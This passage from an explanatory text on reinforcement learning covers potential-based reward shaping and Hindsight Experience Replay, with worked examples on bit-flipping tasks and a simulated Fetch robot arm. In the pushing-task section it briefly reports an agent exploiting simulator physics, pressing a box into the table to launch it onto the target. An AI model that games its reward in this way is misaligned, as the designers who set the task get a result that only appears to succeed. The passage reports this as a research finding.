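Grześ fixes this by treating the potential as zero in whatever state the attempt ends. The last step then earns −Φ(s), where s is the state before it, and this cancels what remains of the shaping. Both agents collect 10 in shaping rewards, so the one with the coin is ahead by 1 again. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the rule is needed. Normally the shaping reward subtracts the potential of a state when the agent leaves it, but if the attempt ends there, no next step follows on which to subtract it. They add that the rule also applies when the programmer cuts a training attempt short after a fixed number of steps.

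Even a constant bonus needs this correction. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and with γ = 0.99 it is the same as giving every state a potential of −100. But if reaching the goal ends the attempt, the zero rule requires the bonus on arrival to be 100 instead of 1. Otherwise, an agent in the last cell of the corridor can earn 11 by entering the goal or 100 by never entering it.

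Some designers leave the correction out on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* does not set final potentials to zero, relaxing the guarantee so that shaping speeds up learning more. This is reasonable when the only reward is for reaching a goal, since a policy that ends close to the goal is at least a start. In the corridor example, it would make the agent miss the coin.

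### Potentials that change during training

So far the potential has been fixed in advance. A designer might prefer to improve it as the agent learns, and in 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved that this is allowed if each step uses the potentials of the right moment:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The agent arrives at s′ at time t + 1 and leaves it at time t + 1, so both terms for s′ use the same version of the potential and still cancel. The final potential must again be zero, or at least not depend on what the agent does, and in tasks that never end the potentials must stay within fixed bounds. Müller and Kudenko note that the link with starting Q-values no longer holds, since no single starting table can replace a series of potentials.

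Bahrpeyma's 2026 review adds two warnings. The first concerns replay, the common practice of storing past steps and learning from them again. Suppose an agent stored a step from 10 cells away to 9 when the potential was −distance, and the designer has since doubled the potential. If the program updates only the arrival term, the reward for this good step becomes 0.99 × (−18) + 10 = −7.8. Updating both terms gives 0.99 × (−18) + 20 = 2.2, which is a valid potential-based reward for the current potential. However, the agent is still learning a different shaped task after each change.

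The second warning concerns potentials calculated from the agent's own estimates or stored experience. The proof then applies to a larger problem whose state includes the learner's inner workings, and its guarantee does not carry over to the original problem. This matters for recent work such as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which relies on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to justify improving the potential throughout training.

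### Advice that is not a potential

Telling an agent which moves are good is often easier than putting a number on every state. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such advice into a changing potential. In one of their tests, on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal at the bottom right, the advice was worth 1 for each move right or down. The agent learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), alongside its Q-values. Φ starts at zero, and the agent trains it on the negative of the advice so that the difference γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) comes to equal the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that starting Φ at zero was enough to keep the optimal policy unchanged.

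*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the 2015 method can change the best policy. The potential depends on the action as well as the state, so shaping subtracts a different number from each action's Q-value and can change which is highest. To undo this, the agent has to add the potential's current value, Φₜ(s, a), back to each Q-value before it compares actions. The 2015 proof instead added back the potential's initial value, zero, which is correct only for the first step.

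The converse proved by Ng and colleagues is another reason to expect trouble. Once the second set of values has settled, the shaping reward equals the advice, so the agent is learning from the task reward plus an arbitrary bonus, the same setup Randløv and Alstrøm started with.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the flaw on a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and advice that rewarded moves away from it. The 2015 method never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration, but the corrected method did. When they reversed the advice to reward moves towards the goal, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Their explanation is that good advice keeps lowering the potential, so the potential is lower when the agent adds it back than it was when it shaped the earlier rewards. This counts against the moves that the advice favours.

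They proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone and uses the advice only when choosing an action, as an extra term whose weight falls steadily from 1 to 0, after which the advice has no influence. This method found the optimal policy on the four squares despite bad advice, and with good advice it sped up learning on the 20 by 20 grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The comparison on the four squares somewhat favours the method, because the weight reached zero after 5 attempts when the advice was bad and after 50 when it was good. A designer who did not know the quality of the advice could not make that choice.

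### The size and offset of the potential

The guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy does not cover how soon the agent will find it. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the benefit of shaping in terms of the reward horizon, which Bahrpeyma describes as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. For the first step in the corridor, the horizon is 10 without shaping and 1 with a good potential. When the horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of states rather than the size of the whole problem.

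Whether a shaping reward is informative depends on what the agent expected. Müller and Kudenko work this out for the first time an agent tries an action, when all the estimates still have the same starting value Q₀. The Q-learning rule raises the estimate only if

R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

Ideally, only a step to a higher potential satisfies this condition. If the starting values are zero, such a step should earn a positive reward, while moving to a lower potential or staying put should earn a negative reward or zero.

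The potential −distance fails this test in the corridor, even though it leaves the optimal policy intact. Suppose there is a wall behind the starting cell, and an agent that pushes against it stays in place. Each push earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1. If the agent tries this first, its estimate for pushing becomes positive while its estimate for stepping forward is still zero, so it pushes again. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate after a dozen pushes is higher than the one a first step forward would produce, so even after one exploratory step forward, the agent would choose the wall the next time it stood in the first cell. It would eventually learn to walk to the goal, because that is worth 19.1 and pushing against the wall is worth only 10.

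Adding 10 to the potential of every cell except the goal removes the trap. A push against the wall now earns 0, the first step forward earns 0.99, and entering the goal earns 10 − 9 = 1. By the theorem, this offset does not change the optimal policy.

The scale of the potential matters too. If the designer doubled the new potential to give stronger guidance, the last cell would have a potential of 18, and the first entry into the goal would earn 10 − 18 = −8. Entering would still be the best choice, but the agent's first success would bring a large penalty. Müller and Kudenko show that to avoid this, the potentials must lie between 0 and the reward for the goal when starting values are zero and ordinary steps give no reward.

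The 1999 grid world has no discounting, so the threshold is zero for any starting value. With the full potential Φ₀, a successful step towards the goal earned 0.25, which is above the threshold. With half of Φ₀, the same step earned 0.625 − 1 = −0.375, which is below it. A step away would then earn −1.625, so the agent still comes to prefer the step towards the goal, but only after it has tried the alternatives.

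Müller and Kudenko first tested a 25-by-25 grid, using the optimal values as the potential, which should be ideal. When the Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it converged quickly but took much longer to become stable, because untried actions had the same estimate as the optimal ones. Starting the Q-values only 0.01 away from 0 solved this.

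They then used a potential based on the distance to the goal, with γ = 0.95, starting values of −1, 0 and 1, and several offsets. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the offset matched the starting value. With the other offsets, it made no progress. For a starting value of 1, the matching offset is −1, which cancels the starting value, as expected from Wiewiora's equivalence.

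When every step gives a reward of −1, the matching offset is much larger, about −20 with γ = 0.95. The final potential must be zero to preserve the optimal policy, so the agent receives about 20 on the last step of an attempt, wherever it is. This requirement caused the slow learning here. Training attempts stopped after 250 steps, and some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier attempt had run out of time. Runs either converged very quickly or not at all.

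When positions are continuous and potentials are positive, a very small advance earns a negative reward, because discounting takes away more than the advance adds. At a potential of 5 with γ = 0.99, the agent has to raise the potential by more than about 0.05 in a single step to earn a positive reward. With negative potentials, a very small retreat earns a positive reward. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by using a potential that grows exponentially and a matching offset, which together make the smallest advance that earns a reward the same everywhere.

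They also trained neural networks on two standard control tasks. The first was balancing a pole on a cart, with a reward of 1 for every step. Shaping sped up learning when the offset parameter was zero or negative, but with any positive value the agent could not balance the pole for more than a moment. The second was driving an underpowered car out of a valley, with a penalty of 1 per step and the car's speed as the potential. The agent solved this task reliably with only two of the offsets, and it did better with the one that cancelled the step penalty. All these offsets leave the optimal policy unchanged in theory, but a designer who uses a potential still has to tune it.

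## Flipping bits: how goal relabelling works

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) with a toy task small enough to work through by hand.

### The bit-flipping task

The state is a row of n bits, and action i flips the i-th bit. Each attempt begins with a random starting row and a random target row. At each step, the agent receives a reward of −1 if the row differs from the target and 0 if it matches. An attempt lasts n steps, which is always enough to reach the target because the two rows differ in at most n bits. It succeeds if the row matches the target at any point.

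The solution is to flip each bit that differs from the target, but the reward does not indicate this. An attempt visits at most n new rows out of 2ⁿ, so an agent whose moves do not yet depend on the target will hit it at most about once in 630 attempts with 13 bits, once in 52,000 with 20 bits and once in 22 trillion with 50 bits, not counting attempts that start on the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that better exploration does not help, because the agent already sees plenty of different rows but there are far too many to search.

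"Hindsight Experience Replay" also says that a distance reward, such as −‖s − g‖², solves this task. For rows of 0s and 1s, this reward is minus the number of wrong bits, so each correct flip raises it by 1. The task therefore cannot show that relabelling is better than shaping, but it shows how an agent can learn without being told how many bits are wrong.

### From a table of goals to a network

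The idea of learning about one goal while pursuing another is much older than HER. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm called DG-learning for tasks in which the goal keeps changing. A companion paper of the same year, Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, describes how it works. Instead of a reward function, the agent keeps a table of distances:

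DG(s, a, g) = the expected number of steps from s to g, starting with action a and then taking the best route

After each step from s to s′, it updates

DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) DG(s, a, g) + α [ 1 + min DG(s′, a′, g) ]

This is Q-learning with a penalty of 1 per step and no discounting, so the agent looks for the smallest value instead of the largest.

The action led from s to s′ regardless of the agent's goal, which Kaelbling notes matters "only for bookkeeping purposes". After each step, the agent can therefore update its estimates for every possible goal. When the estimates are stored in a table, this does not speed up learning for the current goal, but it prepares the agent for the others. When goals kept changing, DG-learning with these updates needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary Q-learning.

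The table needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. That is 1,024 entries with 4 bits, 872 million with 13 bits, and about 6 × 10³¹ with 50 bits.

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the table with one neural network that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. Similar goals often have similar values, so training on some goals can improve the estimates for others. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the player eats pellets in a maze, each pellet was a goal. A network trained on the values for 29 pellets approximated the values for five others well.

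One of their training methods applies the Q-learning rule to a randomly chosen recorded step and a randomly chosen goal. This would be of little use with 50 bits, because a step ends on a randomly chosen target only about once in a quadrillion cases, so the recalculated reward would almost always be −1, as before. HER instead chooses goals that the agent reached during the attempt, which guarantees some successes in the data.

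### The algorithm

HER repeats five operations:

1. **Act.** The program draws a starting state and a goal g. The agent pursues g with its goal-conditioned policy and makes some random moves in order to explore.
2. **Store.** The program saves each step in a memory called the replay buffer. The entry contains the state, the action, the next state, the goal g and the reward under g.
3. **Choose goals.** It selects one or more goals that the agent achieved during the attempt. The simplest version uses only the goal achieved in the final state.
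4. **Recompute.** For each new goal g′, it applies the reward rule to every step again and saves another copy of the attempt, with g′ in place of g.
5. **Train.** It draws random steps from the buffer, some with original goals and some with new ones, and applies an off-policy learning rule to both.

In the bit-flipping experiment, the learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. Training moves its estimate Q(s, a, g) towards

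r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g)

with the same goal g on both sides. A relabelled step has a new goal and perhaps a new reward, but its states and action are exactly as the program recorded them.

### One attempt with four bits

Suppose the row starts at 0000, the target is 1110, and the agent flips bits 4, 2, 4 and 1, counting from the left. The row ends at 1100, one flip short of the target. The program then relabels the attempt with 1100 as the goal.

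| Step | Bit flipped | Row afterwards | Reward for goal 1110 | Reward for goal 1100 | Distance reward for goal 1110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0001 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0101 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0100 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent can tell from the distance reward that only the first flip was a mistake. It can't tell this from the original rewards, because every failed attempt of four flips earns the same four numbers. It can still learn from such an attempt that the rows it visited are not the target, so Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022) go slightly too far when they write, in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, that it learns nothing. This information is some help when it rules out 4 rows out of 16, but not when it rules out 50 out of a quadrillion.

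The rewards in the table are based on the row of bits after each flip, as in the robot experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues. Their formula for the bit-flipping task uses the row before the flip. Taken literally, it would give −1 for all four relabelled steps, because the attempt stops at 1100 and the agent never acts from there.

The benefit for the learner is clearest in the last step, where the agent flips bit 1 in row 0100. Suppose an attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, and γ = 0.98, as in the paper. For goal 1100, this flip has an optimal Q-value of 0. Flipping any other bit has a Q-value of −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98, since the agent then needs two more flips. For goal 1110, flipping bit 1 is correct but has a Q-value of −1, since the agent must still flip bit 3.

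The buffer now holds the same flip from the same row with two different goals and two different rewards. A network that did not use the goal could not fit both. To reduce the network's error, training has to make its output depend on how the row compares with the goal, and the agent needs that comparison to choose the right bit.

The relabelled attempt succeeds, but it is a poor example because it took four flips to reach a target two flips away. Q-learning does not have to imitate it. For goal 1100, flipping bit 4 in row 0000 has an optimal value of −2.94, while flipping bit 2 has an optimal value of −1. Once the agent has enough experience of both moves with that goal, it will prefer to flip bit 2, even though the attempt that first reached 1100 began with bit 4.

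### From 13 bits to 50

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Without HER, it solved the task only up to 13 bits. With HER, it easily solved the task up to 50 bits, where there are 137 billion times as many possible rows of bits as with 13.

This also depends on the network generalising to targets it has never seen. Even after millions of attempts, the agent would have reached only a minute fraction of the possible targets, and a table would hold useful values for few others. Generalising is fairly easy in bit-flipping, because if bit 7 is wrong, flipping it corrects it whatever the other 49 bits are.

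Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018), in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of generalisation in a less regular task. Their agent moved through two rooms with a door, switches and a block it could push. It saw the rooms as an image, and each of the 5,728 possible images was a goal. For each recorded step, they trained a network on many goals drawn at random from the images the agent had already seen. After about 3 million steps, the agent had mastered all the goals, while an agent that learned only about the goal it was pursuing had made little progress. In a separate test, they kept some goals out of training, and the agent learned to reach 60 per cent of them.

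Bit-flipping is also an easy case for relabelling because even an untrained agent reaches states nearly as distant as its assigned targets. On a row of 50 bits, 50 random flips leave the agent about 22 bits from where it started, on average, while the assigned target is 25 bits away on average. In many other tasks, an untrained agent achieves only easy goals at first. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe HER as an implicit curriculum, since the goals an agent achieves become harder as it improves, but this progression depends on each level of skill leading to the next.

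### The same rule with a different goal

For every goal g, the reward rule in the example is

r(s, a, g) = 0 if the next state satisfies g, and −1 otherwise

HER applies this rule unchanged to the recorded step, with 1100 in place of 1110 as the goal. The fourth reward changes from −1 to 0 because row 1100 satisfies the new goal but not the original one.

HER changes the goal and the reward together, so the new record is true. If the agent had been aiming for 1100, these flips would have earned these rewards. If the program instead changed the last reward to 0 but left the goal as 1110, it would change the reward rule and teach the agent that 1100 is as good as 1110.

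Relabelling changes nothing that determines the optimal policy for a given goal, so that policy stays the same. Shaping needed a theorem to show this because it adds F to the reward.

Relabelling changes how often each goal appears in training. In the bit-flipping task, every target is equally likely at first. After relabelling with the final state, half of the stored attempts have a target that the agent reached, and those targets depend on its behaviour.

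If the agent stores its Q-values in a table and outcomes are certain, as they are here, the mix of goals affects only the speed of learning. Each goal has its own entries, so errors for one do not affect another. Kaelbling's method updates every goal after each step. Veeriah and colleagues state that its values for all goals converge to their optimal values if the learning rate is suitable and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. When outcomes are random, choosing goals after seeing what happened can distort the estimates, an error known as hindsight bias.

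In a network, all goals share the same weights. Suppose a small network cannot tell two goals apart, and the correct value of some move is −1 for the first goal and −5 for the second. Training to minimise the squared error makes the network's estimate the average of the two values, weighted by how often each goal appears. If they appear equally often, the estimate is −3. If relabelling makes the first goal nine times as common as the second, the estimate becomes −1.4, and the error for the second goal grows from 2 to 3.6. Relabelling does not change the optimal policy for the second goal, but it makes the network less likely to represent that policy correctly.

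Matthews and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind in *Craftax*, a game of exploration, crafting and combat for which they defined 512 goals. They trained a network that produces Q-values for every goal at once, so each step can update all of them. It made progress on many hard goals but often did worse on easy ones than networks that take a single goal as input. They attribute this to the network having to divide its capacity among all 512 goals, even when the agent was pursuing only one. When they trained it alongside a second network that takes the goal as input, most of the disadvantage disappeared. The networks differed in design as well as in how many goals they learned from, so the result is evidence about limited capacity in general, not about HER in particular.

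HER uses the original reward rule, so it inherits any faults in that rule. If the rule for the Lego task checked only the height of the brick's bottom face, HER would change the goal to whatever height that face had reached and record a success, even if the brick was upside down.

### What relabelling assumes

HER needs no estimate of how close an attempt came, but it makes several other assumptions:

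| Assumption | A case that it excludes |
|---|---|
| Goals can vary, and the agent receives the goal as an input | A video game whose only aim is a high score |
| The program can identify a goal that any given state achieves | Goals written as sentences, with no way to describe a state in words |
| The program can calculate the reward for any goal | A human judge who scores each attempt only against its original goal |
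| The goal does not affect what actions do | A hockey goalkeeper who stands wherever the net is |
| The learning rule is off-policy | A rule that needs fresh data from the current policy for the current goal |
| Skill at the achieved goals carries over to the desired goals | A locked room that no attempt has ever entered |

Veeriah and colleagues stress the need for a goal. They note that the aim in Atari games is to collect as many points as possible, not to reach a particular state. The same was true of the boat in CoastRunners. A designer could invent goals for it, such as places along the course, but reaching them would be a different task from maximising the score.

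Even when a task has a goal, the agent may not receive it. Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez (2021), in *Hindsight Task Relabelling*, studied agents that must work out which task they face from the results of several attempts. HER does not apply directly, because the policy has no goal input to replace. The program also cannot give each recorded step its own new goal, because the agent must infer a single task from all of them. One of their solutions relabels a set of steps from the same attempt with a single task that the attempt achieved. Their agents learned from sparse rewards about as well as from graded ones.

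Identifying an achieved goal can be simple. If the state is a position (x, y) and a goal specifies only x, the achieved goal is the state's x coordinate. Andrychowicz and colleagues consider the assumption that this can be done "not very restrictive" and describe HER as needing no domain knowledge. HER does need less of it than a shaping reward, but someone still has to decide what counts as a goal. If only the first 10 bits of a 50-bit row matter but a goal specifies all 50, the agent spends most of its training learning to set the other 40.

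*Craftax* shows why choosing goals for relabelling can be difficult. The game creates a new world for each attempt, so a complete state would be useless as a goal because the agent would never see it again. Matthews and colleagues instead defined goals such as owning a stone pickaxe, having five pieces of wood and standing beside a furnace. A single state can satisfy all three, so it does not determine a unique achieved goal. HER still helped their base algorithm in a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, but the improvement was marginal in the full game. The experiment does not separate the effect of overlapping goals from the greater difficulty of the full game.

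The goal must not change the effects of actions, a requirement that matches the distinction Schaul and colleagues draw between goals and tasks. A new goal changes only the rewards, whereas a new task may also change the effects of actions. In the hockey example, moving the net creates a new task if there is a goalkeeper on the ice. A shot that missed the old net might not have scored in the new one, because the goalkeeper would have been standing in front of it.

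Relabelling requires off-policy learning because the agent chose its recorded actions for the original goal. Sarsa, the rule used for the bicycle, would base its value for the second flip in the relabelled attempt partly on the third flip, which the agent chose while aiming for 1110. It would therefore estimate how well a policy for 1110 reaches 1100. Q-learning avoids this by using the best next action for 1100.

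The last assumption, that skill carries over, is the hardest to check in advance. Liu and colleagues hope that training on relabelled attempts will improve the estimates for other goals, including the ones the designer wants. Schaul and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation in a maze with four rooms. They trained a network on goals in three of the rooms and tested it on goals in the fourth. It scored about 24 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100. This was clearly better than chance, but it would be a poor result for a designer who cared only about the fourth room.

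A shaping reward requires none of these six things. It works with a single fixed goal and with on-policy rules such as Sarsa. But if goals vary, its measure of closeness has to cover every goal, so the potential becomes Φ(s, g). This adds little work for the designer in the bit-flipping task, because counting the bits that differ between two rows is about as easy as checking whether the rows match.

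In other tasks, one requirement can be much easier to meet than the other. It is easy to check whether a Rubik's cube matches a given pattern, which is all relabelling needs, but the number of stickers in the right place is a poor guide to how many turns remain. The office robot that collects cans is the opposite case. Its battery charge could serve as a rough potential, but it has no final state to reach, because its job is to keep collecting cans.

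## A robot arm trained with both remedies

The bit-flipping task could not show whether relabelling is better than shaping, because a simple distance reward also solves it. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore compared the two on a robot arm. They simulated the Fetch, a robot with a seven-jointed arm and a two-fingered gripper, and later tried one of the trained policies on the physical robot.

### Pushing, sliding and lifting

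The goal in each task was a target position for an object:

| Task | What the arm has to do | Where the target is | Success at the end of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | move a box across a table with its fingers locked | in the same 30 cm square as the box | box within 7 cm of the target |
| Sliding | hit a puck so that it slides along a slippery table and stops | in a 60 cm square, out of the arm's reach | puck within 20 cm |
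| Pick-and-place | grasp a box and lift it to a point in the air | at a height of 10 to 45 cm | box within 7 cm |

Each attempt lasted 50 steps. The reward was 0 on each step that ended with the object within a fixed tolerance of the target, and −1 on every other step. The program discarded any starting position that already satisfied the goal, so the arm could not succeed by leaving the object alone.

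The 20 cm threshold for sliding is loose. A circle of that radius covers 35 per cent of a 60 cm square, so an arm that always sent the puck to the middle, whatever the target, would succeed about a third of the time. A peer reviewer of the paper by Andrychowicz and colleagues asked whether 20 cm was a mistake, because the arm in their video looked far more accurate.

At each step, the policy specified how far to move the gripper in three directions and how far apart to hold the fingers. These quantities vary continuously, so a program cannot list every action and pick the one with the highest Q-value. The researchers used deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), which trains two networks, a critic that estimates Q-values and an actor that outputs a single action. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with high estimated Q-values, and the critic's update replaces the maximum in the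 Q-learning rule with the Q-value of the actor's action. DDPG is off-policy, so it can learn from relabelled attempts.

### Results with a success reward

DDPG without HER solved none of the three tasks, and with HER it solved all of them almost perfectly. Both results are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also gave DDPG a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, to encourage the arm to try new things. They tried 11 sizes of bonus and four ways of dividing up the space, and the best version made some progress on sliding but none on the other tasks.

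In pick-and-place, half of the training attempts began from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. Without this, the researchers could not train any policy for the task. Plain DDPG failed even with these easier starts, so success still depended on relabelling, but relabelling alone had not taught the arm to grasp. The researchers later found that they could train without the recorded state if some targets were on the table and others in the air.

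In the pushing task, the agent exploited the way the simulator allows objects to sink slightly into each other. It pressed the box into the table so that the contact forces threw the box onto the target. The team added a penalty for this, so the reward for pushing did not depend only on success or failure. As with the upside-down Lego brick, relabelling could not have fixed the problem.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the same target in every attempt. HER still did much better than plain DDPG, even though only one goal mattered. It learned faster when the targets varied, and the paper recommends training on many goals even when a designer cares about only one. The evidence doesn't fully support that advice because, as another reviewer pointed out, the two experiments measured success on different targets, and the single fixed target might have been unusually hard.

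### Which goals to replay

HER needs a rule for choosing new goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four:

| Rule | New goals for a recorded step |
|---|---|
| Final | where the object was at the end of the attempt |
| Future | k positions that the object reached later in the same attempt |
| Episode | k positions from any point in the same attempt |
| Random | k positions from the whole of training so far |

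Every rule except "random" solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, whatever the value of k. The "future" rule with k = 4 or k = 8 did best overall and was the only one to come close to perfect on sliding. This is probably because its goals are all places the object reached after the recorded action, so the action may have helped move it there. The "episode" rule also includes places the object had already left.

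With k = 4, one in five stored copies of a step keeps the original goal, and the rest have new goals. With k = 16, only one in 17 keeps it. Performance fell when k went above 8, which the researchers attribute to the shortage of original goals in the data.

Under the "future" rule, every later position is equally likely to become the new goal. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (Luu and Yoo, 2021) instead favours goals for which the critic's estimate is furthest from its new target, on the theory that the agent has most to learn from them. On four simulated manipulation tasks, ordinary HER needed 2.9 times as many samples as this method.

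### Five trials on a physical robot

Andrychowicz and colleagues ran the pick-and-place policy trained with the "future" rule and k = 4 on a physical Fetch robot without further training. A separate network estimated the box's position from the robot's head camera images. The policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. It had trained on exact positions and failed when the camera-based estimate was slightly off. After the team retrained it in simulation with random errors, typically about 1 cm, added to its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5.

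The improvement suggests that noise was the problem, but five trials are very few. A policy that works only 55 per cent of the time would succeed in all five about one time in 20.

In the trials, the camera located the box once, at the start. The policy then ran in the simulator, and the physical arm copied the simulated joint angles step by step. A successful trial therefore showed that the simulated movements worked on a real box, but not that the policy could respond if the box slipped. The robot trials included no policy trained in another way for comparison, and one reviewer thought the result did little to support the paper's main ideas.

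### Replacing success with distance

To test shaping, the team replaced the success reward with one based on distance. Andrychowicz and colleagues give its general form as

r = λ|g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ

where g is the target, s is the object's position before the action and s′ is its position afterwards. They tried λ = 0 and λ = 1 with p = 1 and p = 2. Writing d for the distance before the action and d′ for the distance after it, the four rewards are:

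| | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | −d′ | −d′² |
| λ = 1 | d − d′ | d² − d′² |

Setting λ = 0 penalizes the arm on every step for the remaining distance, while setting λ = 1 rewards it for reducing that distance and penalizes it for increasing it.

Neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any of the tasks with any of these rewards, including −d′², the best of the four. The team also tried rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object, again without success.

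Andrychowicz and colleagues were surprised by this and offered two explanations. One is that the distance reward does not match the test of success. Suppose one policy for sliding always leaves the puck 25 cm from the target, while another leaves it 5 cm away half the time and 55 cm away the other half. Only the second policy ever succeeds, in half its attempts. But the average distance is 25 cm for the first and 30 cm for the second, so a distance reward favours the policy that always fails. Squaring the distances widens the gap, with averages of 625 cm² and 1,525 cm².

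The other explanation is that distance rewards penalize clumsy attempts. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all. This can happen because an arm that cannot yet control the direction of its pushes moves the box farther from the target on average, and so loses reward by touching it. For example, if the box is 15 cm from the target and the arm pushes it 5 cm in a random direction, the average distance rises to 15.4 cm and the average squared distance rises from 225 to 250 cm². The same push does not affect the success reward, because the box stays outside the 7 cm circle.

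A distance reward also gives less guidance in these tasks than it did in the corridor. The formula uses the object's distance from the goal, which does not change until the arm touches the object. With λ = 1, every step before the first touch earns 0, so the arm learns no more about how to reach the box than it would from the success reward. The extra term for the gripper should have helped with this, but it was not enough.

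### What the distance rewards add up to

The reward d − d′ looks like the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues, which leave the optimal policies unchanged. The resemblance is misleading. Let d₀ be the distance at the start and dₜ the distance after t steps. With λ = 1 and p = 1, the discounted sum of the rewards is

(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + …

The distance d₁ appears twice, as −d₁ and as +γd₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)d₁. In the same way, d₂ leaves −(1 − γ)γd₂. The whole sum is therefore

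d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

or, in a more compact form,

d₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹dₜ, summed over t ≥ 1

The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹ add up to 1, so this is the starting distance minus a weighted average of all later distances. The policy cannot affect the starting distance, so the reward ranks policies by how close they keep the object to the target on average. It does not depend on the 7 cm or 20 cm threshold.

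(The sum runs on for ever although an attempt lasts 50 steps. This matches the training, in which the critic treated the last step of an attempt like any other and added the discounted value of the state that followed.)

With λ = 0 and p = 1, the discounted sum is −(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …), which ranks policies in the same order as the sum with λ = 1. The scale differs by a factor of 50 because γ was 0.98. The same is true of the two rewards with squared distances. The four rewards therefore express two objectives, a small average distance and a small average squared distance.

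A potential-based reward with Φ = −d would have been

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = d − γd′

The reward in the experiment was d − d′, which equals F − (1 − γ)d′. The F part adds up to d₀ for every policy, so it does not affect how policies rank. The ranking comes entirely from the other term, a penalty of 2 per cent of the remaining distance on each step. More importantly, the theorem applies when a designer adds F to the task's own reward, and this experiment had no task reward left to add it to.

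A reviewer of the paper by Andrychowicz and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. The reviewer considered HER and potential-based shaping closely related, since both require someone to identify useful intermediate goals, and asked which works better once those goals are known. The researchers replied that HER had done much better than shaping in their environments, but the reviewer answered that the shaping they had tested was not potential-based.

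The missing test would give the arm the usual reward of 0 or −1 plus F, with a potential Φ(s, g) that depends on the goal, and HER would recompute both parts whenever it changed the goal. The designer would still have to choose a scale for Φ, because if it were based on distance in metres, moving the box 1 cm closer would add only about 0.01 to a reward of −1.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* is also unclear about whether the runs with shaped rewards clipped the critic's targets. The standard training recipe clipped them to between −50 and 0, the range of possible returns under the success reward. With λ = 1, an arm that brings the box closer can have a positive return, and one that leaves it alone has a return of 0. If these runs used the same clipping, the critic's targets would have made good pushes look no better than doing nothing. The rewards with λ = 0 would not have had this problem,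 since their returns are never positive.

In this experiment, four simple distance rewards, used in place of the success reward, were not enough for this learner on these tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues concluded that shaping without knowledge of the task does not work well, at least in the simple forms they tried. The results do not show that shaping fails when a designer adds it to the success reward or writes a separate reward for each stage of the task.

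### The same arm a year later

A follow-up study soon weakened even the narrower conclusion. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues released revised versions of the three tasks and an easy fourth one, in which the arm only has to move its gripper to a target. They reduced the tolerance to 5 cm and no longer started pick-and-place with the box in the gripper. They trained DDPG with and without HER, on a sparse reward and on a dense one based on distance, with five seeds for each combination.

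All four combinations solved the reaching task. On the others, the results differed from those of 2017:

| Learner and reward | Three tasks of 2017 | Revised tasks of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, success reward | solved none | usually the harder reward for plain DDPG |
| DDPG, distance reward | solved none | usually the easier reward for plain DDPG |
| DDPG with HER, success reward | solved all almost perfectly | best results |
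| DDPG with HER, distance reward | solved none | learned successfully, but did less well |

HER with a success reward performed best in both 2017 and 2018. But in 2018 HER could also learn from a distance reward, and plain DDPG usually learned more easily from distance than from success. Some of the failures with distance rewards in 2017 must therefore have come from the rest of the set-up. Several things changed between the two experiments, so it is hard to tell which part was responsible. For example, each action lasted twice as long in the 2018 simulation, and the policy's input now included the object's speed.

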